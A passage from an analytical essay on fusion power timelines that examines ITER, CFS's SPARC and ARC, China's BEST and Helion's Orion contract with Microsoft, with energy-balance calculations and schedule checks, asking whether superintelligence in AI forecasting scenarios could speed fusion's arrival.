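ITER's delays came mainly from bad parts, closed factories and poor planning, none of which is a physical-time bottleneck. This is good evidence for fast scenarios, because a superintelligence with a robot workforce could tackle all three problems. ITER's recent progress also supports these scenarios. *Galloping ahead in the Year of the Horse* (ITER, 2026) credits experience and better processes for putting vessel assembly ahead of schedule. Workers lowered the first module in May 2022, and by 2026 they were installing one every two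 or three months.

Sceptics can point out that many skilled engineers designed and checked ITER's faulty parts over many years, yet nobody noticed the faults until the parts had been made. A smarter designer would make fewer mistakes, but probably still some, and it would find them only as quickly as the first parts were made and tested.

The time experiments take becomes more important once ITER starts running. The 2024 schedule has 27 months of research starting in 2034, then a shutdown for more assembly, then deuterium-tritium operation in 2039. Better theory could reduce the number of experiments, but ITER would still need to run plasmas.

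### How stronger magnets shrink the machine

CFS is betting that it can avoid many of ITER's problems by building something much smaller, which requires stronger magnets.

At the temperatures of a D-T plasma, the reaction rate rises roughly with the square of the temperature. Fusion power per cubic metre therefore rises with the square of density times temperature, which is the square of the plasma's pressure. A tokamak can hold only a pressure that is a small fraction, written β, of the pressure of its magnetic field, and the field's pressure rises with the square of its strength B. The result is

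fusion power per cubic metre ∝ (nT)² ∝ β²B⁴

Doubling the field therefore allows 16 times the fusion power from the same volume.

When engineers designed ITER, the best superconductor for its magnets was niobium-tin, which in practice could stand about 13 tesla. A tokamak's field is strongest at the inner side of the magnets and weakens towards the plasma, so 13 tesla at the conductor left only 5 or 6 tesla in the middle of the plasma (5.3 in ITER). Creely, Greenwald and colleagues calculated in *Overview of the SPARC tokamak* (2020) that a tokamak with this field needs a major radius (the distance from the centre of the doughnut to the middle of the plasma) of about 6 metres to reach a gain of 10.

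SPARC's magnets use high-temperature superconducting (HTS) tape, a thin metal strip that carries very large currents without resistance even in strong magnetic fields. Each of the 18 D-shaped magnets weighs 24 tonnes and can produce 20 tesla, according to Génération-NT's *CFS : la fusion nucléaire passe à la vitesse supérieure*. The field falls to 12.2 tesla in the middle of the plasma. SPARC's major radius is 1.85 metres and its plasma volume is about 2 per cent of ITER's, but Creely and colleagues project a similar gain.

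The fourth-power rule overstates the difference in power density between SPARC and ITER. SPARC's field is 2.3 times as strong, which would allow 28 times the power density, but the design figures are about 7 MW per cubic metre for SPARC and 0.6 for ITER, a ratio of about 12. SPARC's designers did not need all the pressure the field could hold, and a lower pressure relative to the field keeps the plasma further from instability.

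Strong fields also push hard on the magnets, and at 20 tesla the magnetic pressure is about 1,600 times that of the atmosphere. Brandon Sorbom, CFS's chief scientist, recalled that reviewers of the early plans worried only about whether the company could build the magnets. That worry has mostly gone. *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026), a post on the company's blog, reports that a large prototype worked in 2021 and that CFS had tested 13 of the production magnets by late August 2026. One of its engineers said the magnets were all basically the same. These reports come from the company itself, but they describe results from finished hardware, not projections.

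### SPARC's predicted gain

SPARC's official goal is a gain above 2, and in public the company mostly talks about passing 1. Creely and colleagues expected a gain of about 11 and 140 MW of fusion power if the plasma holds its heat as well as earlier tokamaks suggest. Physicists measure this with the confinement factor, which is the plasma's energy confinement time divided by the value from a standard formula fitted to past machines. With a factor of 0.7, meaning heat leaks out faster than the formula predicts, SPARC would still exceed a gain of 2.

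Phil Snyder, who leads plasma physics at CFS, argues that a gain of 1 "is not an extremely difficult milestone" because the company designed SPARC for a gain above 10. His argument is sound, but the margin is less than tenfold. By the power balance given earlier, a gain of 10 requires only about four times the triple product that a gain of 1 does. Gain also falls quickly as confinement worsens, and a confinement factor 30 per cent below expectations would cut SPARC's gain from 11 to somewhere above 2.

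Tungsten could be another problem for SPARC, because the walls will shed some of it into the plasma, where it radiates heat away. Muraca, Rodriguez-Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Integrated Modeling of SPARC H-mode Scenarios*, ran a large set of simulations of H-mode, a calmer plasma state. At full field and with 11 MW of heating, the gain stayed above 5 as long as tungsten remained below a certain concentration. With more tungsten, SPARC would need more heating to stay in H-mode, and the gain would fall but remain above 2. At a reduced field of 8 tesla, the gain could still exceed 1 if there was little tungsten. The assumed pressure at the plasma's edge, which is hard to predict, was among the biggest influences on the results.

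CFS could also reach a gain of 1 without H-mode by running the magnets at their full 12.2 tesla and keeping the plasma in its ordinary state, L-mode, which has no minimum heating requirement. *Core performance predictions in projected SPARC first-campaign plasmas with nonlinear CGYRO* (2024) says this approach would require fewer heating antennas at full power in the first campaign and produce fewer neutrons. The paper projects that SPARC will exceed a gain of 1 in a D-T pulse at the end of that campaign.

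SPARC seems likely to reach a gain above 1 if it works as built, but a gain near 10 is much less certain. All the predictions are extrapolations, since nobody has run a D-T tokamak at SPARC's magnetic field.

### SPARC's dates

According to the March 2024 paper on SPARC's first campaign, CFS planned to finish construction by 2025 and make the first plasma in 2026. CFS now expects to start operating SPARC in 2027, so the first plasma has slipped by about a year.

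Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) received the first half of SPARC's vacuum vessel and the first magnet in the second half of 2025, according to its *New hardware, new funds, new partnerships*. Workers installed the first magnet in January 2026, and Génération-NT reported that all 18 should be in place by the end of the summer. In April, two magnets were in the SPARC hall. By 28 August CFS had tested 13 of the 18, so it almost certainly missed the summer target.

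Commonwealth Fusion Systems' *Our SPARC fusion facility is now about 75% done*, from April 2026, is easy to misread because the 75 per cent is an estimate of completed work across engineering, procurement, manufacturing and assembly combined. Engineering and procurement come early, so SPARC still had most of its assembly ahead of it. ITER's experience suggests that hidden faults tend to appear during assembly, but SPARC's parts are much smaller and one company is responsible for all of them.

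In May, workers began installing the second half of the vessel. The two halves form a 96-ton chamber. A news report reproduced in Brothers Judd Blog's *THE FUTURE ALWAYS HAPPENS FASTER THAN YOU EXPECT* (2026) describes a gain above 1 as the machine producing more energy than it consumes, a common confusion about what counts as "energy in".

Shankland wrote in August that SPARC would start operating "in coming months", and CFS told Génération-NT in January that it was aiming for a gain above 1 in 2027. To meet that target, CFS would have to go from first plasma to record-breaking D-T pulses within a year. This does not contradict Loarte, because his figure of 10 to 15 years is for near-peak performance, which SPARC does not need to pass 1. Reaching a gain above 1 in 2028 instead would be an ordinary delay for a new machine and would make little difference to the scenarios.

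The delay so far seems to come from magnet fabrication. CFS already knew how to make the magnets but produced them more slowly than planned. Extra intelligence would have helped mainly by improving the magnet factory.

### From SPARC to ARC

CFS plans to build the first ARC in Chesterfield County, Virginia, and connect it to the grid in the early 2030s. It has signed up buyers for the power and applied for a grid connection, but in April 2026 it had not broken ground. *Impact of energetic alpha particles on core turbulence* (2026) refers to "construction in the early 2030s". If that means building work will start then, the first electricity would come later than CFS plans.

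ARC has grown since its first design. *ARC* (Sorbom, Ball and colleagues, 2015) describes a plant with a major radius of 3.3 metres that would supply 200 to 250 MW of electricity. The current design, Version 3A, has a major radius of 4.6 metres, a field of 11.4 tesla and a plasma current of 12 million amperes. It would produce about 1.1 GW of fusion power and 400 MW of net electricity. The plasma would run in 15-minute pulses with one-minute pauses between them, but the plant would supply the grid without interruption.

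In June 2026 Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) and its collaborators published five peer-reviewed papers on the physics of the ARC power plant, covering the overall design, heat exhaust, disruptions, performance and stability. Two-thirds of the 58 authors are from outside the company. CFS's *New physics papers lay firm foundation for CFS’ ARC fusion power plant* summarises the papers with the claim that "Once SPARC works, we know ARC plants will, too."

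The papers show that a tokamak of this size could plausibly produce about a gigawatt of fusion power without any new kind of plasma, and they report no physics problem that would rule the design out. The performance paper draws on about 100 high-fidelity supercomputer simulations of turbulence. The design has also become less demanding, as the 400 MW depended on a confinement factor of 1.0 in the 2024 abstract *ARC Physics Basis Progress* and 0.9 in *ARC Physics Basis Overview* from 2025.

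ARC's fusion power is still uncertain. *Steady state, core, operational optimization of an ARC-like tokamak* (2026) gives predictions from about 900 to 1,300 MW across models, with the more detailed models generally giving the lower figures. *Enhanced alpha channeling with spin-polarized fuel* (2026) puts the range of projections for ARC at roughly 600 to 1,300 MW, and a separate model in that paper produced 827 MW at a gain of 47.

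With a turbine that turns 40 per cent of the heat into electricity, each megawatt of missing fusion power reduces the electricity sold by about 0.4 MW. If 1,100 MW of fusion yields 400 MW for the grid, then 900 MW would yield about 320, 827 MW about 290, and 600 MW about 200. A plant with any of these outputs would pass the one-plant test if it ran reliably, but its electricity would be more expensive, and a fleet would need more plants.

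The company's claim that a working SPARC guarantees a working ARC is harder to defend, because it depends on what "working" means. In a plasma with gain Q, the helium nuclei supply 0.2Q / (1 + 0.2Q) of the total heating. This was 11 per cent at JET's gain of 0.63, and would be 17 per cent at a gain of 1, 69 per cent at SPARC's hoped-for 11 and 90 per cent at 47. Outside heating is easy to control, but heating from helium nuclei depends on the plasma itself. A SPARC that just passes 1 would therefore confirm the magnets and much of the basic physics, but provide little evidence about a plasma that heats itself. Reaching 10 would be much better evidence for ARC.

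Designers of ARC and similar plants extrapolate from decades of experiments on plasmas that never came close to heating themselves. *Constraints on the magnetic field evolution in tokamak power plants* (2025) warns that fundamental physics must override these extrapolations where the two disagree, and raises the question of what SPARC should settle before CFS fixes ARC's design. CFS partly agrees. Hillesheim, the lead author of the ARC overview paper, calls SPARC "the primary risk retirement platform for ARC".

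SPARC cannot test everything ARC will need. CFS designed SPARC to hold its full plasma current for about 10 seconds, while ARC has to do so for 15 minutes, about 90 times a day. CFS also expects roughly one disruption a day in ARC, or one pulse in 90. In a disruption, the plasma loses its heat and current within milliseconds. The company plans to soften each one by injecting neon and hydrogen, restart quickly, and replace the vessel from time to time. SPARC can test the method, but only a power plant can show that the equipment survives hundreds of disruptions a year. SPARC also has no breeding blanket, and the five papers leave out most of the engineering.

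CFS intends to save time by overlapping SPARC and ARC. It will design the last parts of ARC to be built, including the exhaust system, after SPARC has produced results, and it can start other parts of the plant earlier. This is sensible, but it makes ARC vulnerable to delays at SPARC. In 2024, CFS expected SPARC's first plasma in 2026 and promised ARC for the early 2030s. SPARC has since slipped by a year but ARC's date has not changed, so CFS has less time to learn from SPARC before finishing ARC.

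A superintelligence could help a lot at this stage by searching for better ARC designs, predicting the behaviour of the plasma's edge more accurately and getting more from each SPARC pulse. These are cognitive bottlenecks, and CFS already uses AI tools on some of them. But if superintelligence arrived before SPARC had run, it would be extrapolating from the same earlier experiments that human researchers use.

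### BEST, China's counterpart

If China's robot economy in the race ending of *AI 2027* used fusion, the project closest to a starting point would be BEST, a state project at the Institute of Plasma Physics in Hefei. EUROfusion, which helped draw up its research plan, describes BEST as a compact tokamak that will run on D-T fuel, reach a gain above 5 and test materials, blanket modules and the fuel cycle. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International calls it a step between China's earlier machines and a much larger demonstration reactor.

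BEST is between SPARC and ITER in size, with a major radius of 3.6 metres, and has a magnetic field of about 6 tesla. Its designers have also given more cautious figures, with gains of 1 to 5 and fusion power of 20 to 200 MW.

Construction of BEST began in 2023. On 1 October 2025 workers installed the base of the machine's vacuum container, which weighs over 400 tons, and the Hefei Institutes of Physical Science (2025) gave a completion date of the end of 2027. In July 2026 two of the superconducting magnets passed full-load tests, and Nuclear Engineering International reported that the project was still on track. EUROfusion gives 2027 as the date for first plasma, which would leave almost no time between finishing the machine and running it.

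Unlike the dates for ITER and SPARC, BEST's completion date has not visibly moved. This is encouraging but weak evidence that BEST is on schedule, because a project can keep an official date after it has stopped being credible. ITER knew by October 2020 that it could not make its first plasma in 2025, but it did not replace the schedule until 2024. Much of BEST's assembly was also still to be done in 2026.

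The Hefei Institutes of Physical Science (2026) reported in January that the project aims to achieve net fusion gain and "to demonstrate fusion-based electricity generation by 2030". If it succeeds, BEST could be the first machine to make electricity from fusion. But generating some electricity is much easier than generating net electricity. At the top of its designers' cautious range, BEST would produce 200 MW of fusion power from 40 MW of heating, or 240 MW of heat in total. If the machine captured all of this heat, a turbine with 40 per cent efficiency would turn it into 96 MW of electricity. The heating systems would use 57 MW, leaving 39 MW for refrigeration, pumps and everything else. In the worked example earlier, refrigeration and pumping alone took 70 MW in a larger machine. BEST might therefore generate electricity and still draw more power from the grid than it returned.

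In the Chinese half of the scenario, BEST would be useful mainly for its data and trained engineers. China would then need a design for a commercial plant, and its planned demonstration reactor does not exist yet. The United States is slightly ahead on this point because CFS has a detailed physics design and a site for ARC.

### Where each machine would stand in 2029

If each project kept to its own schedule, without help from superintelligence, it would be at the following stage in 2029, when fusion becomes commonplace in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*.

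| Machine | Latest target | Position in 2029 | Milestone reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITER | Research operation in 2034, D-T in 2039 | Still in assembly | None |
| SPARC | First plasma and gain above 1 in 2027 | Running D-T pulses of about 10 seconds | Plasma gain above 1 |
| ARC | Grid connection in the early 2030s | Under construction | None |
| BEST | Completion by the end of 2027, electricity by 2030 | Running, perhaps with D-T fuel | Possibly plasma gain above 1 |

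At best, two tokamaks would have passed the first of the six milestones, and none would be selling electricity. ARC is the only one of the four that could pass the one-plant test. Superintelligence would have to bring its opening forward by between a few months and four years for it to pass by the end of 2029, depending on when in the "early 2030s" it is due to open. In April 2028, when superintelligence arrives in the story, ARC would at most be under construction, and SPARC would have been running for little more than a year.

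If superintelligence arrives in 2030, the later date in *AI 2040: Plan A*, the same lag could put the deadline for fusion as late as August 2032. An ARC plant that opened on schedule could then pass the one-plant test without any help from AI. The fleet test would still need at least 13 more plants of the same size, and CFS has not yet built the first.

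## Checking Helion's 2028 agreement with Microsoft

None of the tokamak projects plans to sell electricity before the 2030s, but Helion Energy, of Everett, Washington, has a contract to do so. In May 2023 it agreed to supply Microsoft from its first fusion power plant, now called Orion, which it is building at Malaga in the same state. This is the only fusion contract due before the 2029 date in *AI 2027*. If Helion meets the deadline, a fusion plant could pass the one-plant test at about the scenario's date without help from superintelligence.

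### What the contract requires

The contract is private, so outsiders know its terms only from a press release and executives' remarks. Helion (2023) expected the plant to be online by 2028 and targeted 50 MW or more after a one-year ramp-up. Constellation, a large American power company, is the power marketer and manages transmission. Helion must start generating on a set schedule or pay penalties to both Microsoft and Constellation, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft and Helion want to build the world's first fusion plant*. The companies have not disclosed the size of the penalties, so it is hard to say how much a missed date would cost Helion.

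Jackie Siebens, Helion's public affairs director, told a conference that the contract requires Orion to "be connected to the grid and begin operations by the end of 2028". She also said, "We will not, in no universe, have 50 megawatts hit full operation in 2028." Neuhauser (2026) reported both remarks in *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy* and added that it was unclear whether connecting to the grid included supplying electricity.

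There are therefore three different events that a headline could describe as Helion meeting its date:

| Event | Latest stated date | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Orion is connected and begins operations | End of 2028 (Siebens, summer 2026) | The machine runs, though it may use more electricity than it makes |
| "First electrons to the grid" | 2028 (the chief executive, David Kirtley, February 2026) | Some electricity reached the grid, perhaps for seconds |
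| 50 MW | Not before 2029 or 2030 (a Helion executive, summer 2026) | A working power plant, if it keeps this up |

Neuhauser's description of the new wording as a retreat is only partly fair. A plant that opened during 2028 and needed a year to ramp up was never going to reach 50 MW before 2029. But in the summer of 2025 Helion said it would begin supplying Microsoft with electricity in 2028, whereas Helion's *The world's first fusion power plant* now promises only "initial operations" for that year.

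Orion would pass the one-plant test if it sold more electricity than it bought over a year, even if it never reached 50 MW. The fleet test is much further away. A 50 MW plant that runs 90 per cent of the time produces 0.39 TWh a year, so supplying 1 per cent of American electricity would take about 112 plants of Orion's size. Helion's only other announced project of this kind is a 500 MW development deal with the steelmaker Nucor, equal to ten Orions.

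### How the machine makes electricity

Helion's machine is a straight tube that fires in pulses, each lasting less than a millisecond. Helion's *FAQ & technical resources* describes the steps.

1. Magnets at each end of the tube form a ring of plasma. Currents inside the ring create a magnetic field that runs opposite to the field outside, so the field lines close on themselves and hold the plasma in. Physicists call this a field-reversed configuration, or FRC.
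2. More magnets fire the two rings at each other at about 1.6 million kilometres an hour. They collide in the middle and merge, and the energy of their motion becomes heat.
3. A strong magnetic field squeezes the merged ring until it is hotter than 100 million degrees Celsius and the nuclei begin to fuse.
4. The energy from fusion raises the pressure, so the plasma expands and pushes back on the field. The changing field drives a current in the surrounding coils, and the current recharges the capacitors that powered the pulse.

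The fourth step replaces the steam turbine. Kirtley compares it to regenerative braking in an electric car, which returns the car's energy of motion to the battery. Polaris, Helion's seventh and latest prototype, is 19 metres long, with magnets of more than 15 tesla and capacitors that store over 50 MJ, according to Helion's *Converting fusion energy into electricity*. The capacitors would fill 150 shipping containers.

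An FRC also holds more plasma pressure than a tokamak at the same magnetic field strength. The ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure, β, is usually below 10 per cent in a tokamak but close to 100 per cent in an FRC. That allows about 100 times the power density at the same field strength, so Helion can use ordinary pulsed magnets where CFS needs superconductors.

### Deuterium and helium-3

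D-T fuel is a poor fit for this generator because most of its energy leaves in neutrons, and Helion has no steam cycle to capture their heat. The company therefore plans to eventually burn deuterium with helium-3, a light form of helium. That reaction produces a 14.7 MeV proton and a 3.6 MeV helium nucleus. Both are charged, so nearly all of the energy is available to the coils.

Helium-3 is extremely scarce on Earth. A 50 MW plant running 90 per cent of the time would burn almost 3 kilograms of it a year, even if the plant turned 85 per cent of the fusion energy into electricity and had no other losses. Helion intends to make the helium-3 by fusing deuterium with deuterium. About half of those reactions yield helium-3 and a 2.45 MeV neutron, and the rest yield tritium and a proton. The tritium decays into helium-3, with a half-life of about 12 years.

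In a plasma of deuterium and helium-3, deuterium nuclei also fuse with one another, so a machine using this fuel always makes some neutrons and tritium. If the tritium then fuses with deuterium, it also releases 14 MeV neutrons. 1cfe calculates in *Direct Energy Conversion for Fusion* that a steady plasma at 70 keV would burn its tritium this way, but that Helion's pulses end too soon for it to matter.

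*Fundamental Scaling of Adiabatic Compression of Field Reversed Configuration Thermonuclear Fusion Plasmas* (Kirtley and Milroy, 2023), Helion's main peer-reviewed paper, claims that the company's fuel produces several orders of magnitude fewer neutrons than D-T, a larger advantage than the fuel cycle can provide. Every helium-3 nucleus made directly from deuterium comes with one neutron. Two deuterium reactions, one producing helium-3 and the other tritium, followed by the burning of the helium-3, release about 25.6 MeV and one neutron in total. D-T releases 17.6 MeV per neutron, so it makes only about 1.5 times as many neutrons for the same energy. If the plant also stored its tritium until it decayed to helium-3 and burned that too, the ratio would rise to about 2.5.

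The neutrons from Helion's cycle are much less energetic than those from deuterium-tritium fusion, and they would carry 6 to 10 per cent of the plant's fusion energy instead of 80 per cent, so they would damage the walls less. Kirtley and Milroy also describe a separate deuterium plant that would make helium-3 at a small loss of power, but this would only move the neutrons to another building. Either way, making 3 kilograms of helium-3 directly would also make about 3 kilograms of tritium, which Helion would store in solid absorbers.

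Orion may not start with helium-3 fuel. Blum (2026), in *Sam Altman's fusion startup Helion Energy hits 150 million degree plasma temperature*, describes deuterium-tritium as the current fuel and helium-3 as the end goal.

### The energy balance of one pulse

Helion's central argument is that a machine which gets most of its input electricity back needs very little fusion. Write E for the energy the capacitors release into a pulse and r for the fraction that returns to them. Write F for the fusion energy, c for the share of it that charged particles carry, and k for the fraction of that share that becomes electricity. Then

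net electricity per pulse = c k F − (1 − r) E

The share c is 1 for deuterium and helium-3 (ignoring side reactions) and 0.2 for D-T. Scientific American's *Helion Energy wants to build fusion power on a start-up timeline* reports that Helion's models put the conversion of plasma energy above 85 per cent, so k can be 0.85. With 50 MJ in the capacitors, as in Polaris, a pulse breaks even at these fusion yields:

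| Input recovered (r) | Lost per pulse | Fusion needed, deuterium and helium-3 | Fusion needed, D-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 MJ | 11.8 MJ | 59 MJ |
| 90% | 5 MJ | 5.9 MJ | 29 MJ |
| 95% | 2.5 MJ | 2.9 MJ | 15 MJ |
| 97.5% | 1.25 MJ | 1.5 MJ | 7.4 MJ |

At 95 per cent, the figure Kirtley usually gives, Helion needs 2.9 MJ from helium-3 fuel, slightly less than NIF released in December 2022. With D-T fuel it needs 15 MJ, nearly twice NIF's record.

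The plasma gain required to break even depends on how much of the input energy reaches the plasma. According to *The Challenge for Adiabatically Heated FRC Based D-He Fusion*, a critique of this type of reactor, most of the magnetic energy goes into the field in the empty space around the plasma. Recovery losses still apply to all of the magnetic energy. If a fifth of the 50 MJ heated the plasma, the break-even gain at 95 per cent recovery would be about 0.3. If only a tenth did, it would be about 0.6. Both are below 1, so Kirtley, in *How to make fusion electricity without ignition*, is right that such a machine could sell power without ignition, provided recovery is as good as he claims.

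Delivering 50 MW is much harder than breaking even. At one pulse per second, each 50 MJ pulse would have to return 50 MJ more than it used, which takes about 62 MJ of fusion. At ten pulses per second, it would take 8.8 MJ of fusion per pulse. Helion has tested its switches on a rig called Vela, which ran at one pulse per second and moved 11 GJ in total, according to Helion's *Why subscale systems are critical to commercial fusion deployment*. A plant moving 50 MJ every second would move that much in under four minutes.

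A remark Kirtley made in October 2026 suggests the margin might be thin. KultureGeek's *Helion veut doubler la puissance de ses centrales à fusion* quotes him as saying that power electronics lose 5 to 10 per cent of the electricity they handle, and that halving the loss would double a fusion system's output. By the formula above, this is true only if the plant's output is half its losses. A 50 MJ pulse that lost 5 per cent would then yield 1.25 MJ, so producing 50 MW would take 40 pulses a second. Orion's pulses may be bigger, but if its losses were 50 per cent higher than planned, it would still have no net output.

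Kirtley's figures may also be hard to reconcile with each other. If the electronics lose 5 per cent of the energy on the way out and another 5 per cent on the way back, about 90 per cent returns, not 95.

On 22 October 2026 the US Department of Commerce signed a letter of intent to give Helion up to $175 million for high-voltage semiconductors in return for a non-voting stake, according to OKDIARIO's *Hasta 175 millones de dólares para fabricar chips en casa*. Kirtley said the new parts would go into later plants, so Orion will have to reach the efficiency it needs with existing components.

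### What Helion has shown so far

Helion said that Polaris would demonstrate net electricity as soon as 2024. It missed that date and has since changed the goal. The Substack newsletter coralcarbon quotes Helion as saying it now wants Polaris "to demonstrate electricity from fusion", which means converting some of the fusion energy into electricity in the capacitors. Helion says that "net electricity" was a confusing term. The term can be confusing, but the new goal is also far easier to meet, because a pulse that lost 10 MJ and recovered a few joules from fusion would satisfy it.

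On 13 February 2026 Helion (2026) announced that Polaris had achieved measurable D-T fusion and a plasma temperature of 150 million degrees (about 13 keV), both firsts for a private company. The results are significant, and the temperature continues an upward trend. *Magnetic Compression of Compact Tori Experiment and Simulation* (2026) reports ion temperatures of about 5 keV in Helion's earlier work, and according to Kirtley and Milroy the sixth prototype, Trenta, exceeded 8 keV.

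Still, measurable fusion is the lowest threshold in Kirtley's list of steps towards ignition, and he says Helion's founders passed it in 2011. Polaris also may not be hot enough for Helion's preferred fuel, deuterium and helium-3. In Kirtley and Milroy's model, that fuel can reach a gain of 1 with ions at 10 keV if the electrons stay much cooler than the ions, but only above 20 keV if they do not. Polaris is therefore hot enough only if the electrons stay much cooler, as Helion claims and its critics dispute. Helion plans to raise the temperature further to show that Polaris can run on that fuel, according to EnergyTech's *150 Million Degrees of Potential*.

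By June 2026, no published result had confirmed net electricity from Polaris. That month Realta Fusion, a rival of Helion, claimed to be the first private company to turn the energy of a fusion plasma directly into electricity (Sutherland 2026, *A Fusion First*). Realta is not a neutral judge of who was first, but Helion could settle the question by publishing its own measurements. *Measuring electricity production from fusion* (Singh 2025) describes the electrical instruments Helion built for this purpose.

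Very little of Helion's work has gone through peer review. The 2023 paper mainly describes a model, and it takes its Trenta results from a 2021 conference paper. Kirtley and Milroy wrote that peer-reviewed papers on those measurements were underway. Most of the technical resources Helion lists are conference presentations, and the listed journal papers that report experiments on merging plasmas date from 2008 and 2011. Troy Carter, who directs fusion research at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, told Scientific American, "They don't publish, and that's a stance they take."

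Investors have been less bothered by this. In June 2026 they put $465 million into Helion at a valuation of $15.5 billion (Proctor 2026, *Helion Announces $465-Million Funding Round to Support Fusion Energy*), and another $35 million followed in September (Stiffler 2026, *Helion funding round grows to $500M*). They may have seen data that isn't public, but the valuation is weak evidence about the physics.

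### Will the plasma hold together?

John Slough, a physicist who co-founded Helion and led the 2011 experiment, is now a sharp critic of the company. He told Scientific American that firing the plasmas together at such speed and compressing them causes instabilities that destroy the trapped magnetic field before enough fusion occurs. Kirtley replied that Slough relies on dated one-dimensional models and that many instabilities do not have time to grow within a pulse.

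The best-known of these instabilities is the tilt, in which the ring tips over inside the field. Kirtley and Milroy argue that a ring avoids it if it is long enough for its width, where width is measured in the loops that ions make around the field lines. But the rings must also merge, and *Hybrid simulations of FRC merging and compression* (2025), a study by researchers at Princeton and Helion, found that long, wide rings merged only partially or not at all, though extra magnetic field at the ends made them merge quickly and completely.

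Helion is still studying how the rings form and merge. In May 2026 GeekWire's *Helion makes big bet on Tiny Merge fusion testbed* described a machine less than an eighth the size of Polaris that will first be used for this research. Manav Singh, an engineering director at Helion, said that the company had studied the subject on earlier prototypes but that new results had raised further questions. Helion expected to have Tiny Merge running by the end of the summer, with about two years left to apply the lessons to the final design.

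A stable plasma also has to keep its heat for long enough. *Introduction to Fusion Ignition Principles* (2024) calls energy confinement the main difficulty for FRCs and sees no significant breakthrough. According to the *Retrospective of the ARPA-E ALPHA fusion program* (2019), Helion told independent reviewers in 2018 that its machine had reached a confinement time of 40 microseconds at 8 tesla. The critique of helium-3 reactors mentioned above calculates that they need more than 10 milliseconds at fields below 25 tesla, which is over 250 times as long. In the scaling law that Kirtley and Milroy use, confinement time rises with the radius to the power 2.1, so a plasma of the same density and shape would have to be about 14 times as wide to keep its heat 250 times as long.

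The French physicist Timothée Nicolas, whose paper this appears to be, told Neuhauser that Helion's assumptions seem "wrong by orders of magnitude", though he admits he is pessimistic about all fusion companies. A rough calculation with standard reaction rates supports a milder version of his objection. At 25 tesla, a plasma with β of 1 holds about 370 MJ of heat per cubic metre. With deuterium and helium-3 fuel, ions at 50 keV and electrons a tenth as hot, it releases about 29 GW of fusion power per cubic metre, so it needs about 13 milliseconds to release as much energy as it holds. A gain of 0.3 would take about 4 milliseconds, several times longer than the pulses Helion describes.

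D-T needs much less time. At 20 keV, the same calculation gives about a quarter of a millisecond for a gain of 1, which fits inside one of Helion's pulses. At Polaris's 15 tesla, all these times would almost triple. If Helion produces electricity by 2028, D-T seems the more likely fuel, even though the coils can use only a fifth of its energy.

### Will the electrons stay cool?

The calculation above made an assumption about electrons that favours Helion. Electrons add pressure but do not fuse, so hot electrons take up some of the pressure available to fuel ions, and they radiate more energy away. Kirtley and Milroy argue that merging heats the ions directly and that compression then heats ions and electrons by the same factor, so the ions stay hotter. They report ions up to ten times as hot as electrons in Helion's machines.

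Karl Lackner of the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics and his colleagues object that ions lose heat to electrons through collisions, and say that including this in the model makes the requirements for a power plant "much more demanding". By the textbook collision formula, the ions in the example above would lose much of their heat in about 0.2 milliseconds, but the plasma needs 4 milliseconds to reach a gain of 0.3. Stronger magnets would not change this ratio, because a denser plasma speeds up fusion and collisions equally. If the electrons reached the same temperature as the ions, fusion power would fall to about a fifth.

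Helion replies that the ions only have to stay hotter until the pulse has produced its fusion and returned its energy. That is true, but a shorter pulse also produces less fusion. Kirtley and Milroy also argue that fast protons from fusion can strike fuel ions directly and keep them hot, and that real pulsed plasmas contain more very fast ions than the standard reaction rates assume. Both effects would help, and their model leaves them out. But in this example the two effects would have to make up a factor of about 20, and Helion has not published measurements showing that they do.

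A simulation of another device gives some reason for caution. *Integrated 3D fully kinetic simulation of field-reversed-configuration formation with embedded coils* (2026) tracked individual particles and found electrons at about 1.7 keV and ions at about 1.2 keV, whereas Helion needs the ions to be hotter. It attributes this result to heating that fluid models tend to miss, and Kirtley and Milroy's paper uses a fluid model. However, Helion's supersonic collisions should heat the ions more than the electrons, and the company says it has measured cool electrons in Trenta with X-ray instruments. Helion can measure both temperatures in Polaris, and publishing them for a full pulse would do a lot to resolve the dispute.

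### Orion at the end of 2026

Helion is further along with the site than with proving the physics, and permits do not threaten the 2028 date. Orion passed Washington State's environmental review and received a conditional use permit in 2025, and Helion began site work that year. Construction of the fusion generator building started in 2026. Łysoń (2026) reported in *Fuzja jądrowa to już nie przyszłość. Energia gwiazd dostała pozwolenia i działkę* that the state's health department granted licences for radioactive materials and radioactive air emissions in June.

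The problem is the generator itself, which Helion had not started assembling in February 2026 because the design needed more work. For comparison, CFS is allowing a year or more between installing SPARC's first magnet and first plasma. Helion was promising net electricity from its Polaris prototype in 2021, and announced the machine's first D-T results about five years later. To meet the 2028 date, Orion has to go from an unfinished design to a running plant in about half that time.

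Helion can put better ideas into hardware sooner than ITER can, because its experiments last less than a millisecond, its machines are small, and it builds new ones quickly. If any fusion design would let a superintelligence learn quickly, it is probably Helion's. But in *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives only eight months before Helion's deadline, and Orion's generator should already be in place by then.

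### What would show that the date is alive

The most informative evidence would come from Polaris rather than Orion. Helion could fire two otherwise identical pulses, one with D-T and one with a fuel that barely fuses, and publish how much electricity returned to the capacitors each time. The difference would be the electricity from fusion. The second pulse would also show the recovery fraction, which needs to be around 95 per cent. At that fraction, break-even with D-T takes about 15 MJ of fusion energy, so a published yield of a few kilojoules would be thousands of times too low.

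The time to check is the end of 2027, because Helion has to settle the design and begin assembling the generator by then if assembly and commissioning take about a year. Helion could still reach 50 MW in 2029 or 2030 if, by that date, Polaris has returned more electricity than it used in at least one pulse and parts of the generator are being installed in the building at Malaga. If neither has happened, that goal is out of reach for practical purposes. A result in between, such as 95 per cent recovery with a fusion yield of 1 or 2 MJ, would suggest that the method works but that Orion will be late.

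Helion could miss all of this and still meet the contract's wording by connecting a machine to the grid and pulsing it in December 2028. An announcement of "operations" should therefore come with a month's meter readings of the electricity Orion sent out and took in. The year that the one-plant test requires does not begin until Orion sends out more electricity in a month than it takes in.

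## Counting the tritium

ARC, BEST and ITER will all run on deuterium and tritium, and Helion's first plant may too. Deuterium is abundant in ordinary water. Tritium has a half-life of only 12.3 years, so almost none survives in nature. The tritium a fusion plant burns has to come from another nuclear machine or from the plant's own breeding blanket.

### Where civilian tritium comes from

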